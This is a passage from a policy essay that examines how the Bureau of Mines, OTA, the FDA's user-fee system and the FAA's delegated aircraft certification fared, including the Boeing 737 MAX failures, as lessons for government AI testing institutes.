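According to CDC's *History of the Mining Program*, mine safety acts of 1969 and 1977 had made safety research a legal duty of the Bureau. The Bureau's statistics had many users outside the mining companies, including federal agencies and Congress. Much of the research at the closed centers dealt with extracting and processing minerals, which was directly useful to mining companies. This suggests that a legal duty and a wide range of users protected the Bureau's work better than usefulness to industry did, though some materials research also survived.

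### When the service moves

Part of the Bureau's work continued after it closed, because a government can close a body and transfer its services to another. The proposal for AI institutes doesn't distinguish between closing a body and ending its services. A mining company might rely heavily on the Bureau's statistics and have no private source for them. But if the same statisticians will publish the same tables from the Geological Survey, closing the Bureau hardly affects the company. It has a strong reason to lobby for the statistics but hardly any to lobby for the Bureau. A developer that values government testing might likewise accept it from a security agency, even if the public then learned less about the results.

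Transferring an agency's work takes more than suggesting that another organization could do it. When Congress closed the Bureau, it moved working teams elsewhere. The House voted to do something similar with OTA, but the final bill left OTA's work to whichever organizations chose to take it up. The Senate's appropriations committee had warned that merging OTA into CRS would "substantially harm" CRS. The National Academies hired about fifty former OTA staff, but by 2001–02 Congress's requests to the Academies had fallen back to the usual level.

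GAO began a trial of technology assessment in 2002 with a study of fingerprint scanners and similar technology for border control. It completed 16 assessments by April 2020, fewer than one a year, while OTA had published twenty to thirty reports a year in its later years. In 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. The team has since published assessments of generative AI, including one in 2025 on its environmental and human effects. Blair told Statecraft that GAO's work still lacked the peer review and expert advice that had made OTA's studies strong. Even if that judgment is too harsh, Congress went most of a generation without a full replacement for OTA, whose work Packard had expected other agencies to take over.

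Members of Congress have tried many times to reopen OTA. Rush Holt, a Democrat and former physicist, introduced a bill in 2001 that attracted 87 cosponsors but never left committee. Later amendments asked for only $2.5 million. One of Holt's failed 248 to 164, and io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* reported that 217 Republicans voted against it and 155 Democrats voted for it. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported defeats of 236 to 191 in 2017 and 217 to 195 in 2018, when the vote split largely along party lines. In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million for OTA, but the final law left it out.

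GAO's growth has made reopening OTA harder to justify. When Congress commissioned a study of its need for scientific advice, the National Academy of Public Administration did not assess a revival, because Congress had spent years building up GAO instead. *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), from Rep. Casten's office, reports that there was wide support for more technology assessment at a House hearing in December 2019, but that only a few members seemed committed to bringing OTA back in full.

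Congress can revive an agency it has closed. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises on how agencies make decisions, then revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. Congress has not revived OTA, and thirty years after OTA closed, an article on the history site Bunk still lamented its absence.

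## The FDA: drug review paid for by the companies reviewed

A mining company could keep operating without the Bureau of Mines, but a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid a growing share of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews.

After clinical trials, a company sends the FDA an application with evidence that its drug is safe and works. Specialists in fields such as medicine, chemistry and statistics each write an assessment, inspectors may visit the factory, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug. If it doesn't, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems, and the company can fix them and resubmit the application.

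### The bargain of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) allowed the FDA to charge user fees to the companies whose drugs it reviews and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised faster decisions. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, its goal was to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. Priority applications are for drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, and it can meet them by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it.

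FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current fees. In fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that needs clinical data, and half that for one that doesn't. It also pays $416,857 a year for most brand-name products already on the market. These fees are small compared with the sales a company can lose while waiting for approval. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in the application fee in less than two days, so a company that expects such sales should be willing to pay it to save a month.

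Fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the drug review program in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal year 2025, they covered 77 percent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*.

A company pays a fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides, and the agency pools the money. Most of the revenue comes from an annual charge on approved products. The FDA still has little financial reason to approve more of them, because a formula in the law fixes the year's total before the agency divides it among the companies, and an extra approval mostly lowers what the others pay.

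Congress also tried to stop itself from replacing taxpayers' money with the companies'. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if its ordinary funding stays above a floor, based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it had to spend at least $287.6 million of that ordinary funding on drug review, and it spent $399 million. Cutting that spending to just below the floor would save Congress little more than $111 million and lose the FDA well over $1 billion in fees. This strongly deters Congress from going below the floor, but it could still have cut its contribution to drug review by more than a quarter without losing any fees. A separate floor applies to the agency's overall budget for salaries and expenses, which Congress could have cut by more than half before reaching that floor.

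The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials and the drug industry negotiate a "commitment letter" setting out the review goals and what the fees will pay for. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. Lawmakers treat renewal as a bill that has to pass, partly because the FDA might otherwise have to lay off reviewers. BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association, recalls that in past rounds the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as the expiry date approached.

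The threat puts pressure on both sides, since reviewers would lose their jobs and companies would wait longer for decisions. It also means that if the FDA missed its deadlines, it would have to explain why to the companies at the next negotiation, which may matter more than any formal penalty.

### Faster reviews

Reviews became much quicker after 1992. KFF Health News reports an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average at more than 29 months when the law passed and the median now at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber also says that 70 percent of new medicines once reached patients abroad first, and that about 70 percent are now approved first in the United States. The Chamber is a business lobby, and an average isn't directly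 comparable with a median, but the improvement is too large to result from how it was measured.

The Act brought in money, staff and deadlines all at once, so it is hard to say which of them sped up approvals. In 2003, Daniel Carpenter and several colleagues reported that approval times depended on how many staff the FDA had, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. If that is right, Congress could have achieved much of the speedup by paying for more staff with taxes. It hadn't done so before 1992, though, and a budget that companies help to defend may grow more reliably than one that depends on Congress alone.

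Under the original Act, company fees funded only the work the companies were waiting for, the FDA's review of their applications from submission to decision. Only later renewals let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs for harm after they went on sale. For years, then, the fees sped up approvals while the agency had to fund much of its later safety work from other sources.

### Approvals just before a deadline

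Carpenter then asked whether the deadlines had affected the quality of the decisions. He published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 with Evan James Zucker, a medical student, and Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they compared the timing of approvals before and after the Act for all the new drugs ("new molecular entities") that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once the FDA had deadlines, its approvals bunched in the last weeks before them.

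According to the study's original figures, reported in the trade magazine MM+M, since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the two months before a deadline. Of these, 14 percent later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 other drugs.

According to KFF Health News, drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline did worse than those it gave extra time and scrutiny. That points to haste. Drugs approved just before the deadline were probably harder cases than those approved early, since reviewers can clear a plainly safe drug quickly, but drugs held past the deadline should have been at least as risky. However, the extra time may also have let the FDA screen out some of the riskier drugs or add warnings to labels before approval.

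FDA staff replied in the journal that the data contained errors and that they could not find the same pattern in the agency's own records. The authors corrected their data but stood by the main conclusion. Such errors matter because the groups were small. The percentages represent about 14 troubled drugs approved just before a deadline and six or seven among the others. If, for illustration, five of the 14 had actually been approved at some other time, the rates would become about 10 percent and 5 percent, and the gap would shrink from more than fourfold to about twofold.

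In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of coauthors again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that more of those drugs later had safety problems. This supports the first study but isn't independent confirmation, since Carpenter worked on both. The bunching is easier to accept than the link to safety problems. Under FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the clock for a new drug starts 60 days after submission, so the 10-month and six-month goals fall 12 and 8 months after the company applies. Those are the median approval times in the Chamber's letter. If the Chamber counts from submission, the typical new drug is still approved at about the deadline.

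Psychiatric Times quotes the authors as recommending more staff and less reliance on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. They did not propose ending the fees. Congress could keep the fees and loosen the deadlines, but companies pay in exchange for predictable decisions and would be unlikely to accept the same fees without them.

### The layoffs of 2025

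In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. The layoffs began on April 1 and reached the policy staff of the generic drug office, who write guidance for companies. The FDA then missed deadlines for publishing guidance. Pink Sheet's *FDA Reforms Missed By FDORA Could Find Vehicle* carried a notice that those employees were later returning.

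Paying for a job through fees did not always protect it. In minutes of a February 19, 2026 meeting with industry, the FDA (2026) acknowledged severance payments to laid-off employees who had done work that the fees cover. They may not all have been reviewers, because fees also pay for guidance, policy and administration, so the department may have kept its promise in a narrow sense. But reviewers rely on this support, and in its letter the Chamber asks for money to restore the number of reviewers after "the significant workforce reductions of the past year." Some reviewers may have left without being laid off.

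The FDA's drug review program used the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees in fiscal year 2025, up from 5,001 the year before. But at the February meeting, officials said that the count included people on paid leave and a burst of hiring before the cuts, and that they expected it to fall over the next two years. The agency's main drug center had filled only one of four new reviewer posts that a fee adjustment for rising workload had paid for.

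The FDA collected $1.46 billion in fees in 2025, spent about $100 million less than that, and ended the year with $414 million in reserve, up from $297 million. Congress restricts the fees to drug review, so the government could not spend savings from cutting fee-funded jobs on anything else. An administration that wanted only to save the Treasury money would have had little reason to cut them. But this administration also wanted a smaller workforce, and Pink Sheet's *User Fee-Funded Staff Would Drop In FY 2026 US FDA Budget* reported that the administration's next budget request would further reduce the number of fee-funded posts.

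Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the companies learned from the FDA's financial report that payroll paid from fees had risen during a year of layoffs, and asked why. They were annoyed to learn that the increase was partly severance pay. At the next meeting, on February 24, the FDA (2026) recorded their complaint that they had supported a new arrangement for the agency's reserves because officials had assured them the money would go toward hiring. They argued that the law did not allow the FDA to pay severance from fees. The FDA disagreed, and pointed out that the layoffs would let it lower the companies' future bills, leaving them better off overall. Industry replied that it "had not asked for these RIFs" (reductions in force).

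That exchange is good evidence that companies depend on FDA review. The FDA was offering them lower fees for a smaller agency, and they wanted controls to make sure that their money paid for drug review. They also wanted to slow the growth of fees, so their concern had limits. Whatever companies said privately in the spring of 2025 did not prevent the layoffs. Their main leverage came later, when the FDA needed their agreement on the next five years of funding.

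### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's current authority to collect fees expires on September 30, 2027. Talks on its replacement began in late 2025, and BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reported that the administration seemed to have put aside its long-standing unease about fees. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had criticized them, and according to Pink Sheet's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*, an FDA deputy commissioner echoed him at a conference, calling for reform to secure public trust. A Democratic congressman at the same conference defended the fees, saying they worked.

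The FDA published the proposed agreement in August 2026. It includes dedicated money to restore reviewer staffing, which the Chamber supports, and reports on whether the agency is hiring. This is the clearest case of industry's dependence helping to repair the FDA, but the law hasn't passed, and the new period would not begin until October 2027, two and a half years after the layoffs.

The administration also got something from the agreement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that a company would pay half the application fee if its evidence included a new early-stage trial in the United States, and that only American small businesses would still qualify for a fee waiver on their first application. Policymakers have an incentive to attach other policies to a bill that has to pass. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* asked in May whether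 the final package would preserve the traditional exchange of stable funding for predictable, science-based review.

So far the renewal is on schedule. BIO has promised to work for passage before the deadline, and the Chamber has asked Congress to act well before then. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027. After the November midterms, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

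On balance, the fees seem to have protected the FDA's capacity over the long run, though they couldn't prevent sudden layoffs ordered from above. Pressure to keep the program funded comes from several sources, and reviews are far faster than they were. The case that fees have worsened the FDA's judgment is weaker, given the dispute over the deadline studies, and the agency still rejects enough applications that businesses complain. But the companies do influence the conditions in which the agency makes these decisions. In the February 2026 finance talks, the FDA negotiated with staff from BIO and PhRMA (the main trade association for large drug companies) and representatives of Alkermes, Bayer, Eli Lilly and Vertex.

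The wider negotiation also covered the FDA's refusals to approve drugs. The Chamber complains that the agency sends too many of these refusals, called complete response letters, for drugs it eventually approves, often because of problems at a factory. The Pink Sheet reported that the House Appropriations Committee also wanted to know how the agency could have resolved such problems in the first round of review. Under the proposed agreement, an outside firm would look for ways to avoid unnecessary refusals, and companies could meet with officials after a factory inspection to discuss what needs fixing.

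Some of this would help patients as well as companies, since patients can't get a good drug while its maker waits to reapply. The FDA could also extend the deadline once, by three months, to deal with the inspection findings. That gives reviewers a little of the flexibility that Carpenter's team thought they lacked. But reviewers may come to treat a refusal as a failure of service, and an outside study meant to reduce avoidable refusals may be less thorough in finding drugs that the FDA should have refused.

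Consumer groups had less access to the negotiation. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that officials gave them an overview of the proposed agreement on April 20, less than a month before the technical talks with industry ended. That meeting was the sixth in a series of consultations, so the groups had had earlier chances to comment. They asked for independent researchers to have access to data. If the data included the FDA's review records, outsiders could check whether drugs the agency approves near a deadline are less safe.

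## The FAA: how aircraft certification was delegated to manufacturers

Drug companies shorten the wait for approval by paying the FDA to hire more reviewers. Aircraft manufacturers, which by law need similar approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have shortened their wait by having their own engineers do much of the reviewing on the FAA's behalf.

### Three certificates

An airliner needs three FAA approvals before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building copies of that design. An airworthiness certificate, issued for each aircraft, confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

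The type certificate takes the longest, usually five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel that the Transportation Secretary appointed to review aircraft certification. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the design, and the FAA decides which rules apply to it. The manufacturer then submits plans for the tests and analyses that will show the design meets each rule. Inspectors check that the parts used in the tests match the drawings, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. Finally, a board confirms that every item is complete and issues the certificate. Throughout, the manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does, which is the job it can delegate.

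A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for use in the United States without FAA certification, and no private body can certify it instead. In the earlier model, the manufacturer's dependence on the FAA is therefore close to the value of its whole business in new aircraft. An AI developer, by contrast, can release its model without an institute's tests if it dislikes them.

The FAA's approval is also valuable abroad. The United States negotiates agreements with individual countries, whose regulators then accept some FAA findings instead of repeating the work. A Malaysian airline was the first to carry passengers on Boeing's 737 MAX, two months after the FAA certified the design. It could hardly have started so soon if Malaysia's regulator had evaluated the whole design itself.

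This acceptance depends on foreign regulators' trust in the FAA, which takes time to build. Chromalloy, an engine parts company, told the FAA that it had worked for years to get foreign authorities to accept data approved by the FAA's designated engineers. It opposed the plan that became the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) because nobody had coordinated it with those authorities. The FAA answered that it would rather start the program and work out the international questions later. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to want the FAA to be respected as well as fast, although the harm from a slow review is much easier to see.

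### From designated engineers to designated companies

The federal government has used private individuals to inspect aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing designated engineering representatives. These were private engineers, often employed by a manufacturer, who could approve technical data for the government. In 1956 the agency began delegating to whole organizations, starting with makers of small airplanes, engines and propellers. Congress wrote the power to delegate into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and later delegation programs covered alterations and major repairs. By May 2004 the FAA had 4,333 individual engineering and manufacturing designees and 135 delegated organizations.

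Manufacturers helped to design the next step. The FAA's 1993 notice *Delegation Systems Working Group Task 1* set up a group under an advisory committee to work on delegation. General Electric's engine business, a member of the committee, later said it was pleased that the FAA had kept the spirit of its recommendations. In 2003, Congress told the FAA to create certificates for design organizations, which would give companies privileges much like those of a delegated organization, but with the authority of a certificate. The FAA cited this instruction as evidence that Congress supported its approach.

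The 2005 rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which replaced the older programs for organizations by November 2009. GAMA (2005), the trade association for makers of general aviation aircraft, called it "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry." Of the 36 people and organizations that commented on the proposal, 11 broadly supported it and 14 opposed it. The opponents included United Airlines, which did not want to reapply for authority it already had, and two unions that represent FAA staff. Some commenters thought the FAA should hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the program did not use money that could have paid for more inspectors.

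One commenter asked the FAA to list the governmental functions it would never delegate. The FAA declined, and removed the list of specific functions from the draft so that it could delegate anything the law allowed. It also put most of the details in internal orders, which it can change without issuing a new rule.

### How a company's employees make findings for the FAA

A company that wants an ODA must write a procedures manual describing the functions it will perform and how. If the FAA approves the manual and sees a need for the delegation, the company sets up an ODA unit, a group of its own employees who act for the FAA. The FAA can refuse even a qualified company.

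The company also chooses the unit's members. Under earlier programs for organizations, the FAA had approved each appointment. Boeing, Piper and the Aerospace Industries Association objected to continuing this, arguing that the FAA should check the company's system for choosing people, not each choice. The FAA largely agreed, though it kept a review at first. Under its 2009 policy, a company could normally choose members without FAA agreement after two years, or sooner if it had shown that it could choose them well.

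For each new design, FAA staff decide which parts of the certification plan to delegate. They are supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety. Suppose a manufacturer wants to cover its seats in a new fabric. A design engineer burns samples in a laboratory and writes a report showing that the fabric meets the fire rule. A unit member, who may work in the same building, reads the report and finds on the FAA's behalf that the fabric complies. FAA staff can study the test data, check a few numbers or accept the finding as it stands. Unit members can also issue some certificates, including airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft.

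The FAA still issues the type certificate for a new airliner and remains responsible for its safety. It can inspect the manufacturer's records at any time. It can also withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason, and the manufacturer cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board.

The company pays its unit members and decides whether to promote them. The 2005 rule treats them as legally separate from their employer while they do FAA work, and requires the company to protect them from interference. But an engineer who refuses to sign a finding may also do other work for the manager who wanted it signed.

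Boeing's experience suggests that this was a real problem. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, the FAA found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent it were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the FAA required Boeing to agree that the two most senior people in its ODA "will not advocate" for the company. That November, 39 percent of the unit members in an internal Boeing survey said they had experienced "undue pressure." Boeing commissioned the survey itself, which makes the result more credible, but the survey doesn't show how often members gave in.

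Separating the two roles has been difficult. A summary of the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concludes that Boeing's structure still did not make unit members independent enough. Boeing later reorganized its ODA, but according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, which covers an expert panel's 2024 findings, managers could still punish members through their salaries and their priority in booking holidays.

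### Oversight before the accidents

Boeing is the only company with an FAA office devoted to its ODA. That office had 42 employees to oversee 1,500 Boeing employees with certification authority, or about 36 each, according to a press report quoted in the forum thread *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020). The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees across the industry and about 1,340 people in the FAA's whole certification service.

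Designees did most of the certification work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, and that by November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Special Committee gives a slightly different starting point, 35 of 93, but on both counts the share rose from about a third to nearly nine-tenths. These figures count tasks without accounting for how important each one was. An agency could sensibly delegate 94 percent of the decisions if it kept the dangerous ones and its staff could identify them.

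The Transportation Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), had doubts about that well before the accidents. Its *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) describes a tool meant to direct FAA engineers to the riskiest projects. Engineers reported that the tool tended to rate projects as low risk even when they entered warning signs, such as a company's inexperience with a design. The FAA withdrew it for revision in 2009. The auditors also reviewed FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 of companies under the older programs, and found 45 cases that suggested FAA staff had not checked the certification plan carefully enough at the start. One manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on a new engine component.

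The auditors also described a dispute over whether to remove a unit member who had decided that an aircraft complied with the rules on fuel systems. FAA engineers thought he had ignored wording that plainly showed it did not, and they insisted that the manufacturer remove him. The manufacturer disagreed, and he kept approving data for the FAA during nearly a year of discussions before the manufacturer temporarily suspended him. The FAA removed him permanently only after the auditors' visit, although the law had let it withdraw a delegation at any time.

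Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) found that the FAA did not know how many people it needed. Its staffing model treated ODA companies of all sizes alike and left out the Boeing office. At four of the six oversight offices the auditors studied, team leaders worried about staffing and a backlog of projects. Of the 159 engineers and inspectors on those teams, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections in 2014, partly because they were confused about the requirement.

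One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees who did manufacturing work for the FAA, but reviewed only nine of them in a year. The OIG's statistician thought a proper sample would have been almost 60. If one in ten of the 400 were doing faulty work, a random sample of nine would miss all of them about 38 percent of the time, while a sample of 60 would miss them about 0.1 percent of the time. The companies in the study also had 411 people doing FAA work at suppliers, and the FAA reviewed 16 of them, none abroad.

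The problems FAA teams did find were often trivial. About half of the 123 findings in one set of their audits were minor, such as paperwork errors. In one case, a company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. In another, the FAA and a company took more than a year to resolve a finding about informal notes left in a project folder. Industry representatives also complained about this, and wanted the FAA to spend its time on critical and novel designs. Four of the companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, but FAA offices had no consistent way of using them.

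Two members of Congress who worried about delegation had requested the audits, Daniel Lipinski the first and Peter DeFazio the second. But Congress had also ordered a study of certification, and in May 2012 the resulting committee of FAA and industry members recommended that the FAA expand its use of ODA. The committee thought the agency's slow move away from checking individual projects was limiting the savings. The auditors agreed that the FAA should supervise companies' systems and concentrate on the biggest risks, but found that it had delegated the work before it had the data, guidance or staff to supervise in that way.

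### The case for delegation

The people who know most about a new wing or engine usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA would struggle to hire such specialists for every system on every aircraft, and some would have little to do between projects. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate work to manufacturers' staff for this reason. The FAA argued in 2005 that delegated organizations' approvals were as good as its own, though it was judging its own program.

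Delegation is also quick and fairly cheap. The FAA estimated that moving from one of the older programs to an ODA would cost a large company about $13,500 at first and a similar amount each year. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney put its annual cost at $138,900, although the FAA couldn't tell whether that was the extra cost or the total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of delivering a new engine late. The FAA also promised to keep doing approvals directly for any company that asked, so companies chose delegation because it suited them.

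The strongest evidence for delegation is that flying became much safer while the FAA relied on it. The Special Committee reports that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with more than 10 million commercial flights a year in the United States. If delegated approvals had been routinely careless, some of the resulting deaths should have appeared in these figures.

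The comparison makes delegation look somewhat better than it should. Fiscal year 1996 was unusually deadly and included the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters. Better training, technology and procedures also explain much of the improvement. More seriously, the figures cover only American airlines and leave out American-made aircraft flown by foreign airlines. Both 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, happened in fiscal year 2019, but that year's figure of 0.6 excludes them because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

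### The FAA's dependence on manufacturers

The FAA acknowledged in the 2005 rule that its "dependence on designees" had grown. By 2015 it had told the auditors that aircraft production and repair in the United States "would be unacceptably delayed" without the ODA program, and that the industry's growth required the agency to delegate more and more.

The earlier model of dependence applies here, except that the regulator depends on the company. If Boeing's unit members stopped making findings, the FAA's best substitute would be its own staff. Even if the 1,500 people with certification authority spent only a tenth of their time using it, the FAA would need 150 full-time employees who knew Boeing's designs to replace them. That is more than three times the size of the office that oversaw the unit.

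This weakened the FAA's strongest threat, which was to withdraw Boeing's delegation. The FAA could legally do that in a day, but it would then have had to do the work itself or let deliveries stop, and airlines, suppliers and members of Congress would have complained. Fining Boeing was easier. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, over problems that included tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors' false records. A settlement resolved them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke its terms. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compared the settlement with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion in the years when most of the violations occurred.

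The FAA also relied on manufacturers to tell it where the risks were. Early in a project, its staff decided what to delegate, using the company's own description of what was new. The rules did not require a company to disclose the assumptions behind its design, such as how quickly a pilot would react to a fault, although companies usually disclosed the critical ones. If a description made a new system look routine, FAA staff might delegate its certification and have no reason to look at it again.

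Manufacturers' need for certificates made the FAA's certification work very hard to abolish, but it did not lead them to lobby for more agency staff. They could get faster approvals by taking over the work themselves, and they supported the rule that let them do so. AI institutes could also be tempted to delegate their work, since developers employ many of the people who best understand their models and would gladly lend their expertise to an institute with a backlog.

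## The Boeing 737 MAX: what delegated certification missed

The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 was the most damaging failure of its system of delegation. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual repeatedly pushed the nose down. A 2021 Department of Transportation OIG audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so skipped steps do not explain the failure.

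### What the software did

The MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines, which had to sit higher and farther forward than the old ones. The change affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

Pilots raise a plane's nose by pulling back on a control column. The column should get harder to pull as the wing nears a stall, when it no longer produces enough lift, so that pilots don't pull too far by accident. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains that without extra software the MAX might have failed the FAA's handling rules in some high-speed maneuvers.

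Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of them at a time. When that sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. If the reading was wrong, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight, and it could do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

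In 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. Boeing therefore raised the maximum stabilizer movement per MCAS activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any malfunction, and assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

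0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and described the result as "catastrophic." The redesigned MCAS needed only about nine seconds to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. A pilot that slow would face more than twice the movement that Boeing had planned for.

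The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to notice a fault and three more before acting. A test pilot knows which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

Boeing's safety analysis had another weakness. It rated one kind of MCAS malfunction "hazardous," which meant that the chance of it had to be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. The analysis reached that target by multiplying two probabilities:

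1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The first is the chance that the aircraft is flying in an unusual part of its range of speeds and maneuvers, and the second is the chance that MCAS fails. The reviewers thought the first figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. Without it, MCAS would have had to be a thousand times more reliable to meet the same target. A "catastrophic" rating would have mattered even more. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, so with that rating Boeing could hardly have relied on one sensor.

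### Who decided, and what the FAA knew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed most of these decisions from Boeing's emails and internal documents. The table combines the committee's account with the international reviewers' findings. "Unit members" are the Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf.

| Decision | Who made it | Who reviewed it | What the FAA knew |
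|---|---|---|---|
| Describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system called speed trim (2013) | Boeing employees | A unit member, who agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the unit member told the FAA |
| Relying on one sensor | Boeing engineers | A unit member questioned it in 2015, but Boeing kept the design | Boeing's certification documents did not make it clear |
| Assuming a four-second reaction | Boeing, using FAA guidance | At least four unit members knew of the ten-second test | Its own guidance, but apparently not the test |
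| Making MCAS stronger at low speed (March 2016) | The MAX program's general manager and chief engineer | Boeing did not redo its failure analysis | Staff involved in test flights knew, but the offices overseeing Boeing and pilot training did not |
| Leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual (March 2016) | Boeing, which asked the FAA's permission | The FAA office responsible for pilot training, which agreed | That MCAS existed, but not that Boeing had just strengthened it |

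The chief engineer later told House investigators that he had approved the stronger version without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers and, like the FAA, lacked a full picture of the system.

Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look routine. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it had to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million with that customer alone, and nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

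Notes from the 2013 meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." Boeing's lawyer told the House committee in 2020 that the participants had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the lawyer had omitted the rest of the record, according to which Boeing would use the name internally and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

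In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator and estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote to colleagues that the company would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. He had also asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

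Some unit members saw problems. After a test flight in June 2016, one worried about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly or a sensor gave false readings. Boeing's engineers looked into the concern, decided the system's behavior broke no real requirement, and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA about the concern, and no rule required them to.

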